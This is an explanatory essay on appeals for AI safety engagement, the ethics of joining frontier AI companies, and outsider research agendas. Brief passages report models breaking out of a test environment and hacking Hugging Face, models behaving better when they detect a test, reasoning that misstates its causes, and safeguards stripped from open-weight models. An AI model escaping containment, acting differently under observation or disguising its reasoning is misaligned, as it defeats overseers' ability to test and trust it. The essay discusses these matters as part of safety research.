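# Getting involved in safe and explainable AI: what scientists, engineers and policymakers are asked to do, and whether it works

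## What are scientists, engineers and policymakers being asked to do about AI?

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence do what its users and society intend, resist misuse and stay under human control. Researchers in the related field of explainable AI look for ways to explain a system's outputs in a form people can use. Since 2015, scientists, executives and other public figures have published open letters and essays about where AI is heading, most of which end by asking someone to act. The writers assume that AI's course is not yet settled and that those who take part will help set it, but they disagree about what taking part means.

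*Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) addresses scientists who have become disillusioned with AI. Bruce Schneier is a security technologist and Nathan Sanders is a data scientist. IEEE Spectrum published their essay in October 2025, and Schneier reposted it on his blog, Schneier on Security. They concede most of the complaints about AI: deepfakes, deadlier warfare, exploited data labellers, heavy energy use, and a few large companies gaining more control over the industry. But they fear that people with the power to steer AI "will view it as a lost cause and sit out that process".

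They propose four kinds of action for scientists, adapted from those they drew up for policymakers in their book *Rewiring Democracy*. Scientists should reform the industry by agreeing on ethical norms for AI research, and by using and publicising developers who follow them. Scientists should also resist harmful uses of AI by documenting them, and use AI responsibly to help the communities they serve. Finally, they should renovate institutions that AI may disrupt, such as universities and professional societies.

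Schneier and Sanders cite several examples to show that a good outcome is possible: translation for sign languages and indigenous African languages, tools that help policymakers take in the views of many constituents, and the prediction of protein structures, which won a Nobel Prize in 2024. These are fair examples of useful AI, but they are weaker evidence that scientists can change how the large AI companies behave, since most involve people using AI rather than changing the industry.

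### Do scientists see AI as a lost cause?

The essay's picture of scientific opinion comes from two surveys. As evidence of optimism, Schneier and Sanders cite a Pew Research Center study in which 56% of AI experts predicted positive effects on society. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly narrower finding, that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a very or somewhat positive effect on the United States over the next two decades, compared with 17% of the general public. The experts were 1,013 US residents who had been authors or presenters at 21 AI conferences, and they were surveyed between August and October 2024. Pew did not weight their answers because nobody has reliable figures on the make-up of the whole profession, so the results represent only the people who replied. Among them, men were far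 more hopeful than women (63% against 36%).

A 2023 Arizona State University survey of 232 scientists supports the pessimists. According to Schneier and Sanders, respondents were more concerned than excited about generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code and so on) in daily life by nearly three to one. *Generative AI and academic scientists in US universities* (Arroyo-Machado, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the sample as scientists with doctorates in six fields, including biology, geography and civil engineering, at US research universities. The team invited 777 members of a standing panel, and 30% completed the survey. But only 7.5% of the scientists first approached had joined the panel, so the overall response rate was 2.2%. The team found little sign that respondents differed from non-respondents, and put the margin of error at plus or minus 6.4 percentage points. The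 paper covers other questions from the survey, so the three-to-one ratio comes only from Schneier and Sanders's essay.

The two headline numbers therefore come from different questions, one about the country's next 20 years and one about feelings towards a technology in daily life. Pew also asked its experts a version of the second question, and 47% were more excited than concerned, while 15% were more concerned than excited. That is again about three to one, but in the opposite direction. So the gap between people who work on AI and other scientists looks real, and perhaps wider than the 56% suggests, although the surveys were a year apart and Pew asked about AI in general.

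Small changes in wording can change such answers a lot. Arroyo-Machado and colleagues gave random subsets of their respondents different versions of a question about regulation. When the only choices were to leave generative AI to private industry or to ban its deployment until researchers had studied the consequences, 50% chose the ban. When the team added a middle option, having the government regulate only after that research was done, support for the ban fell to 8%. The subsets were small, between 50 and 77 people, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

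None of this shows that disenchanted scientists stay out of shaping AI, which is what Schneier and Sanders fear. Of the Arizona State respondents, 65% had already used generative AI. In a larger and more recent poll by Nature, of 1,907 scientists in 75 countries, nearly 48% felt negative towards AI and 30% positive. Yet almost 60% thought they would fall behind without AI tools, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported, which suggests reluctant use. The polls don't show whether the same people would write a standard, test a model or advise a minister.

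### How companies make a frontier model, and why nobody can simply read it

Most of the appeals concern a few frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In this debate, insiders are people employed by these companies, and outsiders are people who work on AI at a university, a government, a nonprofit or another firm.

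A model of this kind is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Engineers start with random weights and have the model predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. They then train the model on examples of good answers, on ratings from people or other models, and on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs.

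Before release, the company runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do (its capabilities) or tends to do. It then usually does one of two things. It can keep the weights private and sell access through an app or a programming interface, which lets outsiders put questions to the model but not examine its internals. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, study and alter, after which it cannot take them back. Companies also use models internally before release, and a dangerous model can do harm then too.

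Having a model's weights is not enough to understand how it works. Nobody wrote a rule for when the model should refuse a request, so there is no line of code to inspect. A refusal results from billions of unlabelled numbers acting together. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside the model. An easier method is to read its chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. That text can be informative, but it may leave out or misstate what produced the answer.

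Safety and explainability are different, though easily confused. A lender's system might give every rejected applicant an accurate, readable reason and still treat some applicants unfairly, while a translation program might harm no one even though no one can say how it picks its words. Explainability can help with safety because people who can see why a system did something are more likely to catch a fault before it matters and to know whether a repair worked.

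### How the request changed, 2015 to 2026

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter on robust and beneficial AI. Its signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and thousands of others, many of whom worked in AI. They called for "expanded research" and stated the goal: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They addressed mainly AI researchers and attached a list of topics to study, but did not ask anyone to stop existing work.

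In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, thousands of AI scientists and technology leaders, again including Musk, signed a letter calling for a six-month moratorium on developing advanced models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*. They described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race". The Future of Life Institute published this letter too, but this one asked companies to pause, and asked governments to make them if they would not.

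Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement wasn't addressed to anyone in particular and specified no action, which probably helps explain why the heads of competing companies could all sign it.

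The requests then turned to institutions. In September 2024 a group of scientists proposed that countries set up authorities to respond to AI incidents and risks within their borders. These authorities would cooperate with each other, and in the long term there would also be a new international body (Fortune, 2024). A year later some 200 experts and former political leaders called for international "red lines", meaning bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, they suggested that nations draft the lines, scientists publish standards that others can verify, and global forums endorse them by 2026, with a binding treaty to come eventually.

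#### The employees' statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, staff at AI companies published a statement asking the US for a way to pace AI. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. The statement's own page, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,171, and the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) later put the number above 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice president for AI safety, Anca Dragan.

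According to the signatories, the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability "to understand or control the resulting systems". Society might then need to slow development to gain time. But the signatories argue that each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

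ABC7 Los Angeles' headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), overstates the request. As Stan points out, the signatories asked for the option to slow down, not for a slowdown now. The statement is therefore much milder than the 2023 pause letter, even though its signatories included people with far more direct control over the pace of development.

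OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, while Meta declined to comment to CNN. Endorsing it required little of the companies, because the text sets no deadline, names no specific tool and commits no employer to anything. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, went further in his comment in *Pacing the Frontier*, saying he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Still, the competitive pressure the signatories describe gives a company a real reason to want a rule that also binds its rivals, and a signature alone doesn't show whether an executive was sincere.

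#### The scientists' letter of October 2026

The latest appeal followed a summer of security failures, which began when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter on containment (Reuters, 2026, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*). The Spanish news agency EFE counted 420 (CNN Chile, 2026, *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo*). David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said the group had drafted it after conversations across the AI and security communities (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

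The signatories asked organisations that build or test models capable of cyberattacks to immediately adopt "strong sandboxing mechanisms including airgapping", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). A sandbox is an isolated environment for testing software, and an air gap means that it has no internet connection. They asked governments to work towards formal oversight, with an international body that would standardise containment practice and keep a register of containment failures, which it would eventually make public. They also asked for more research on AI safety, which was the only request in 2015.

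As described in the press, the proposed body would set standards and record incidents, a more limited role than the "regulator" in several headlines. How it would compel a reluctant company or country is unresolved, which is awkward because the signatories complained that voluntary commitments are not enough. A month earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a White House safety accord that had no formal enforcement mechanism.

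Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. According to Reuters, he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. His argument weighs more against the letter's alarm than against its proposed remedy, since bad engineering is itself a reason to set standards for test environments. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had cast doubt on the need for a new body a few days before the letter, telling Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to address risks from rogue AI systems. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was more receptive to the general idea. Nichols notes that he had recently suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing and release of models and collect incident reports.

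Over eleven years, these appeals were addressed mainly to researchers, then to companies, and then to governments. Engineers are rarely named, but they would have to do much of the work requested in the October letter because they build the test environments.

| Group | What the appeals ask of them | Who asks |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Study how to make AI safe and how to contain it; agree on ethical norms; document harmful uses; publish standards that others can verify | Signatories of the 2015 and October 2026 letters; Schneier and Sanders; the red-lines group |
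| Engineers | Isolate models capable of cyberattacks during testing; report containment failures; help design tools for pacing AI development | Signatories of the October 2026 letter and of *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Policymakers | Set up national authorities and an international body; agree on red lines; support an international effort to develop pacing tools | Signatories of the 2024 and October 2026 letters; the red-lines group; signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* |

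## Does staying out leave the outcome to others?

Most of these appeals rest on the ceding argument, which holds that if careful people stay out of AI, less careful people will decide how it turns out. Schneier and Sanders use a mild version in their essay on Schneier on Security, where they worry that people able to steer AI will sit out. Insiders put it more bluntly. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes safety researchers who feel that "other, less conscientious people take their place" if they stop, and that they risk taking part in enormous harm if they carry on.

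In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. AI development will go ahead whatever any one person does.
2. How it turns out depends on what the people taking part choose to do.
3. When a careful person stays out, someone who cares less about safety takes the place.
4. Therefore careful people should take part.

This argument understandably appeals to someone nervous about joining a dangerous project, because the danger will be there regardless and joining may reduce it. But it requires that the person be unable to stop the work yet able to change how it turns out. Both can be true, just as a junior officer can't cancel a voyage but may still keep the ship off the rocks. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much influence one person has.

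### Would AI go ahead anyway?

A single researcher who stays out almost certainly leaves the outcome to others. Several well-funded companies are competing to build much the same thing, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that people can steer AI but cannot stop it. But one person's inability to stop AI doesn't mean that nobody can, and even if nobody can, its pace might not be fixed. Someone who can't prevent a technology may still make it arrive a little sooner, which matters if the world needs the time to prepare.

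The British philosopher Glover (2003) concludes that when harm builds up gradually, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it, however small. *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, illustrates this with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they have scruples about doing it again, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit goes home believing that he has harmed nobody, although the village has lost as much food as before.

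If faster AI development is harmful, the harm is probably of this gradual kind. Suppose 1,000 engineers together bring a dangerous capability forward by a year. Each one's share is about nine hours. Nobody would notice nine hours, but counting every share as zero leaves out the whole year. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's paper, contrasts gradual harms with cases that have a sharp boundary, like an election, where votes beyond the winning one change nothing. A yes-or-no decision about releasing a model is closer to an election, because most of the staff have no effect on it and a few people have a great deal. The bean example also supports joining, since a small contribution to safety isn't zero either.

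Some critics think that people make AI inevitable partly by believing that it is. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon describes colleagues who "have accepted that the whole race is happening" and so concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible. If thousands of people each carry on because they expect the others to, together they keep the race going.

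This is a fair account of how a group can trap itself, but no member can escape just by understanding the trap. The race continues even if one researcher stops believing in it. Bengio's own historical example shows the same problem. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, and within a year the plan had collapsed because, as Bengio tells it, neither side would leave the race first.

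Many people would have to stop together, which is why the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to slow every company at once. Benton is optimistic that engineers can build the technical tools, but he finds political will and legal protection missing. Companies need that protection because agreeing among themselves to hold back might break antitrust laws against collusion. "AI will go ahead" is therefore a sensible forecast under present arrangements, which an individual choosing a job has to take as given but a legislature can change.

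### Do the people taking part decide how it turns out?

Staying out only partly leaves the outcome to others. If those signatories are right about competition, even the most powerful insiders have limited control over the pace, and a researcher several levels below them has less. Insiders may have more say over narrower matters, such as which tests the company runs before a release or how it isolates a model during testing. Bengio thinks the company heads have more freedom than they use, but he grants that staff have far more information and resources than the public.

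Like insiders, legislators, judges, customers and outside researchers make choices that shape AI. A scientist who turns down a job at OpenAI and spends the next five years writing testing standards is still taking part. Most of the appeals since 2015 ask for participation in this broad sense, and here the argument that staying out leaves the outcome to others is hard to reject. If nobody with technical knowledge and a concern for safety will advise a ministry, it will take advice from whoever offers it.

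The argument becomes much more contentious when people use it to justify working at a company whose products they think are dangerous. Philosophers have debated that kind of choice for half a century, mostly with weapons laboratories in mind.

### Who takes the place of someone who refuses?

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams described a young chemist, George, who has trouble finding work. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, George has poor health and small children, and the family is suffering because his wife has to work. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the person who gets the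 job instead will pursue the work with much more zeal.

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) later imagined Sophie, a doctor whose charity work saves ten lives a week. If the next applicant would have saved nine, Sophie's real contribution is one life a week. He reasons the same way about harm. If Sophie instead becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and causes no more emissions than the next applicant would have, her choice leaves nobody worse off. MacAskill mainly wanted to defend people who take controversial jobs to give their salaries away, rather than people who take them to change how the work is done. But he adds that someone who would do less damage than the next person has a reason to take the job even without donating.

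The careers charity 80,000 Hours promoted this reasoning in its early days and then retreated from it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for being slow to correct a version that it now considered misleadingly simple. If someone else would take the job, your true impact is smaller than it looks, but this doesn't show how much smaller. Employers often struggle to fill skilled jobs, so the post may stay empty if you turn it down. Even if it is filled, the best candidate may be far better than the second best.

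Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, rejects the simple comparison between you and the person who would replace you. If you refuse a job, someone else leaves their own job to take it, a third person fills that job, and so on. A proper calculation would add up the effects of every move.

A real applicant for an AI job has to guess whether the next candidate cares less about safety, whereas Williams could stipulate that George's rival was keener on the work. The runner-up for a post on a safety team also applied to do safety work, so the two candidates probably differ more in skill than in concern for safety. The runner-up for a post making models more capable may well worry less about safety, but that job gives its holder less say over it. The argument that staying out cedes the outcome to others is most convincing for posts with real authority over risky decisions where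 the other candidates are indifferent to safety, and there can't be many such posts.

### Putting numbers on one person's contribution

Suppose a company must decide whether to delay a risky release, and one post has real influence over the decision. In this invented example, the probability of a safe decision is 0.30 if you hold the post and 0.28 if the next candidate does. Your contribution is the difference, 0.02.

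You then have to subtract any harm, because your work may also help the company build more capable models sooner, which gives everyone else less time to prepare. Here too, only the difference between you and the next candidate counts, so if they would speed up development just as much, your taking the job adds no harm. But the stronger candidate is often stronger at every part of the job, including the parts that speed up development, so suppose the harm from the extra speed is 0.01.

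Finally, you have to compare the best other use of your time. Say that you could raise the chance of a safe outcome by 0.015 at a government testing institute, after allowing for whoever would have worked there instead. The sum is then:

(0.30 − 0.28) − 0.01 − 0.015 = −0.005

On these figures you should turn the job down, though by a tiny margin.

| Input | Figure used | Where the two options tie | Can anyone measure it? |
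|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a safe decision with the next candidate | 0.28 | 0.275 | No. The employer may know who came second, but not how that person would have decided |
| Extra harm from speeding up the work | 0.01 | 0.005 | Barely. Colleagues can compare people's output, but not what an earlier capability costs the world |
| Value of your best alternative | 0.015 | 0.01 | Roughly, from the record of people who have done similar work |

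The result depends on the gap between the two candidates' figures, not on the 0.30 itself. Figures of 0.80 and 0.78 would give the same answer. Changing the gap by half a percentage point is enough to reverse the result. If the next candidate's figure were 0.20, taking the job would be clearly better, by 0.075.

The complications that 80,000 Hours and Todd raise can also reverse this result. If there is a one-in-four chance that the company would leave the post empty if you refused, and an empty post gives a figure of 0.20, the expected figure without you drops to 0.26. Your contribution then doubles to 0.04, and taking the job is better by 0.015. If the company would certainly fill the post, but the runner-up would go elsewhere and add 0.01 there if you took it, taking the job is better by 0.005.

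The example is also simpler than any real choice because it measures everything in one unit. A safe decision at one company is not the same as a safe outcome for the world, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other. Nobody can observe what someone else in the same job would have decided, either. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. Otherwise, it advises judging more robust factors, such as whether the organisation does important work and whether you are a good fit for the role, since a good fit makes you harder to replace.

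Guesswork also leaves room for wishful thinking. Bengio recalls that for a long time he believed what he "needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. A researcher who wants the job can nearly always find a reason to raise the estimate by 0.01, and one who wants an excuse to turn it down can nearly always find a reason to lower it.

#### When everyone does the same sum

If every careful candidate withdraws and the company appoints someone who doesn't care about safety at all, the figure falls to 0.10. The careful candidates as a group were therefore contributing 0.20, ten times what you found when you considered only yourself.

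Both numbers are correct. Your withdrawal causes a loss of 0.02 while the runner-up is still available, and 0.20 once all the other careful people have gone. Each of you therefore needs to know what the others will do. If each leaves because one person's contribution is only 0.02, their combined departure causes a loss that none of them counted. This is the best case for the argument that staying out cedes the outcome to others, though it works better as advice to a profession than to one member of it.

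People can leave harm out of their individual calculations in the same way. An Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post replying to MacAskill cites Allen, who claims to have worked on Wall Street for more than three decades. Allen asked how much money everyone in the mortgage securitisation industry would have to give to charity to undo the harm they had caused, and answered, "More than they have ever made." Each of them could have argued that someone else would have done the same deals, but even if they were all right, the industry still caused the harm.

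### Does it matter who does the harm?

Williams used George's case to argue against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) sums up two of his complaints: utilitarians hold people responsible for what others do, and nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep their integrity. For Williams, if George refuses and a keener chemist makes better weapons, that chemist is responsible for them. George's opposition to chemical warfare is also part of who he is, so he can't treat it as just another unpleasant feeling to count among the results.

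80,000 Hours similarly concedes that taking a harmful job can be wrong even if someone else would otherwise take it, just as it is wrong to shoot someone whom a hitman is about to shoot anyway.

Glover strongly disagrees and thinks that people who put their own moral purity first usually make others suffer for it. He also denies that overriding a moral feeling destroys a person's integrity. Someone revolted by experiments on animals may consider what the experiments contribute to medicine and decide that the first reaction was exaggerated. Above all, he separates judging acts from judging people, so we can admire someone who refuses on principle and still think the refusal was a mistake.

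MacAskill replies that a commitment may rest on a mistake. A climate campaigner might refuse to work for an oil company because such work normally harms the climate. If an unusual job there would help the climate, the campaigner's deeper commitment to the climate is a reason to take it. MacAskill's example is Friedrich Engels, who worked at a capitalist firm he hated so that he could support Karl Marx. The comparison with AI is imperfect because Engels did good with his salary, while a safety researcher usually hopes to do good through the job itself. It therefore matters much more to the researcher whether the job allows that.

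His other example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them inefficient, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Glover's paper describes almost the same plan in a less heroic setting, where a scientist takes a job in weapons research intending to work as slowly as possible without being fired. Glover warns that this means continually deceiving colleagues, that the habit may spread to the rest of the scientist's life, and that self-disgust may weaken the conscience that prompted the plan. Schindler is a plausible exception because the stakes were so extreme and clear. Someone who joined an AI company to slow it down covertly would need to be very sure that their situation was similar.

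Most safety-minded staff try to influence their employers openly, and for them the more likely danger is that their own views gradually change. MacAskill acknowledges that people may absorb their colleagues' values, and suggests telling so many people your intentions that abandoning them would be embarrassing. An AI researcher could do this by writing down, before starting the job, which company decisions would be grounds for leaving.

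### Every company can use the same reasoning

According to Bengio, each American AI company believes that it must reach the most powerful systems first because only it will use them morally, but they can't all be right. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes this belief from the inside. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left in 2026. If you think your company is more likely than its competitors to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay there. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing forward as desirable. This is one former employee's reading of the company's motives, but it shows how people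 can end up far from their original position through steps that each look reasonable.

Racing can make AI less safe even if every company sincerely believes it would be the safest leader. Suppose three companies each believe AI will go safely with probability 0.30 if they lead and 0.20 if a rival does. Each speeds up to gain the extra 0.10, but their rush lowers the actual probability to 0.15, whoever leads. That is worse than the 0.20 each company expected if a rival led at the original pace.

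A defender of the careful company can reply that an argument may be true for one person even if everyone else abuses it. Glover finds the familiar question "what if everyone did that?" less useful than it sounds. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he points out that a fair version has to include the circumstances. The question is then whether all scientists should work on weapons when an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job, which leads back to asking what difference one person makes. Glover also considers a country that disarms because the world would be better if every country did. If no other country follows, it may be destroyed. A careful AI company that stopped alone might likewise just hand its lead to a rival.

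That reply is sound as far as it goes, but the company still needs evidence that it is more careful than its rivals and that its presence doesn't make them hurry. It also has good reason to support rules that would bind both it and its rivals. Supporting such rules even when they go against its own interests is a better sign of sincerity than its opinion of its competitors.

### Lending a good name, and refusing together

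A respected scientist who takes a post lends the work some standing. Glover thinks the reply that any replacement would do the same overlooks what a refusal can achieve. If the scientist takes a job in weapons research, the disappointed candidates complain about the job market and nobody thinks worse of the research. A scientist who turns the job down on moral grounds may slightly change the moral climate of the profession, and can then campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite.

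This matters most for well-known people. The next-best candidate may be able to run the same experiments as a famous safety researcher, but won't reassure recruits, investors and legislators as much. Glover concedes that the effect is small for almost everyone else. A refusal by Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and campaigner, might have mattered enormously, but most people attract no such attention. Glover also accepts that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking the weapons job. An AI company may also deserve its legitimacy. If it really is safer than its rivals, its good reputation does some good if it draws staff and customers away from them.

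Refusal could matter more directly if many people refused. The 0.10 chance of a safe decision in the worked example was based on the assumption that the company could fill every post with someone equally able. If it couldn't, the work would slow down. Suppose a long enough delay would let safety research catch up and raise the chance of a safe decision to 0.60. Mass refusal would then be better than staying in the post, which gives a 0.30 chance, if it were more than 40% likely to force that delay.

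The worst result is that the careful people leave but the company doesn't slow down. Nobody can say in advance how many people would have to refuse to prevent this. Glover compares the effects of refusing to a run on a currency, in which each sale lowers confidence and prompts more sales, and admits that it is often impossible to tell where such a run will begin or how fast it will grow. A few resignations might persuade many others to resign, or might equally leave a workforce that worries less and is less attractive to the next careful applicant.

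### Silence and public refusal

Someone who declines a job without saying why tells the employer almost nothing, and the recruiter calls the next candidate. Unless that person does something useful elsewhere, they have left the outcome to others. Someone who refuses publicly and explains why is still taking part, because they are trying to change what the company, its staff or the government does.

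In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Lowenstein (2025) recounts the observation behind the book. Nigeria's railways performed badly, yet there was no clamour for reform because the most disgruntled freight customers had switched to private truckers. Lowenstein adds that governments such as Cuba's have tolerated some emigration because it makes unrest less likely.

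A frontier AI company could lose its critics in the same way if its most worried employees leave quietly. But Hirschman also saw that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining might leave. That threat is stronger when the person is hard to replace. An engineer whom the company badly needs has more leverage than a safety researcher whom it could replace within a month, even if the researcher has much more to complain about. Employees who are easy to replace individually can gain some of the same leverage by acting together.

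People can also leave first and speak later. According to Public Books' *Listen Closely*, General James Mattis resigned as US defence secretary in late 2018 after profound disagreements with President Trump, then refrained from criticising him publicly until June 2020. Coxon spoke at once, announcing his resignation from Anthropic in a widely shared post. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that public attention to AI risk surged over the following days. They also note that the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so the surge can't be attributed to the resignation alone.

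Others had left AI companies with similar warnings before. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), the difference this time was that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Leaving and speaking out from inside seem to have reinforced each other in this case, because the departure drew attention to the warning and the support of those who stayed made it harder to dismiss as one disaffected employee's complaint.

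Speaking up takes time and effort and can damage a career, so a person who weighs only their own likely influence may decide not to bother. Hirschman originally treated speaking up ("voice") as a burden, and leaving ("exit") as generally easy unless loyalty held people back. He later thought this was true only in normal times. The protests that followed the US invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970 reminded him that people don't always experience speaking up as a burden. Someone who assumes that it is always a burden will therefore tend to underestimate how many others might join a public refusal.

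## What can researchers outside the companies do to make AI safer?

Researchers who turn down or leave jobs at frontier AI companies can still work on many safety problems. A good guide to these problems is a list that scientists drew up in Singapore in April 2025 and revised after meeting there again in May 2026. Eight academics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, drafted the original version, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025). They based it on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, and on earlier lists from companies, governments and universities. More than 100 participants from 11 countries then commented over several rounds. The organisers left out policy research and included only technical work on making general-purpose AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful".

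The 2026 meeting also drew more than 100 people, this time from 13 countries. Academics, officials and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei contributed. They largely agreed on which problems are worth studying but not on which matter most, so researchers choosing a problem have to look elsewhere for a ranking.

In 2025 the scientists sorted the problems into three groups: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. A year later they added a fourth, societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse that are not prevented. It had been a small part of control, but cyberattacks and sexual deepfakes made with AI had since multiplied. The contributors also paid more attention to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and to models that recognise when someone is testing them. A new companion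 guide covers agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

They conclude that developers could probably have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. In those cases, the companies lacked a strong enough reason to use these methods, and more research would not have changed that.

### Which problems need a company's own model?

One pressing task in risk assessment is to find out whether a model behaves better when it notices a test. A researcher can write each scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one that looks like ordinary office work, and compare the model's behavior. If the model behaves well only in the first version, its good test results are weak evidence that it will behave well in use.

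Developers of trustworthy AI want to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from their models, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful. They can train a model to suppress this knowledge, which researchers call unlearning, but someone with the model's weights can train it back in. When other teams attacked the best unlearning methods, the protection lasted only a few hundred steps of retraining. A researcher with a new method can test it by trying to retrain the knowledge into the model.

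Research on control includes checking whether a model's visible reasoning reflects how it actually reached its answer. Suppose the correct answer in a multiple-choice test is always B. If the model starts picking B because of the pattern but gives some other reason each time, its reasoning would mislead a person reading it. A researcher can measure how often this happens by adding and removing the pattern.

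Researchers can help make society more resilient by working out where a harmful model came from. People sometimes remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and share it under another name. Comparing its weights with those of known models may reveal the original.

| Group | Example task | What it takes | What still needs a company's model or records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Compare behaviour in obvious tests and lifelike ones | Realistic scenarios and many queries, but little computing power | Finding out whether the newest model behaves differently under test |
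| Development | Remove dangerous knowledge, then try to train it back | Text on the dangerous topic, a model's weights, and computing power for repeated retraining | Finding out what a company's model learned, and whether the method works on it |
| Control | Check whether visible reasoning mentions a planted pattern | Questions with known answers, a model whose full reasoning is readable, and modest computing power | Finding out whether a company's training taught its model to disguise its reasoning |
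| Societal resilience | Trace a harmful model to its original | Copies of models in circulation and computing power to compare them | Measuring how much of a company's own research its AI now does |

Outsiders can therefore start work in all four groups with open-weight models, which the 2026 contributors put 3 to 12 months behind the companies' best. A flaw in an unlearning technique will usually show up on an older model too, so the delay matters little for inventing methods, but it is a serious obstacle to checking whether a newly released model is dangerous. Outsiders also can't assume a method that works on a small model will work on a much larger one.

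### What have outsiders found?

Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping dangerous facts out of a model's training works better than suppressing them later. They filtered text about biological hazards out of the training data, then tried to teach the model the missing material. The filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to this as models protected after their main training. This is one of the more encouraging results for open-weight models, whose developers can't install a safeguard after release. But testing each filter requires a new training run, which is slow and expensive, and nobody yet knows which other kinds of dangerous knowledge filtering would keep out.

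Company staff were among those in Singapore who said competitors could cooperate on shared filters, since the filters are easy to pass on and no developer benefits from having the text they remove in its data. This suggests interest, but it is not evidence that any company changed its training because of O'Brien's work.

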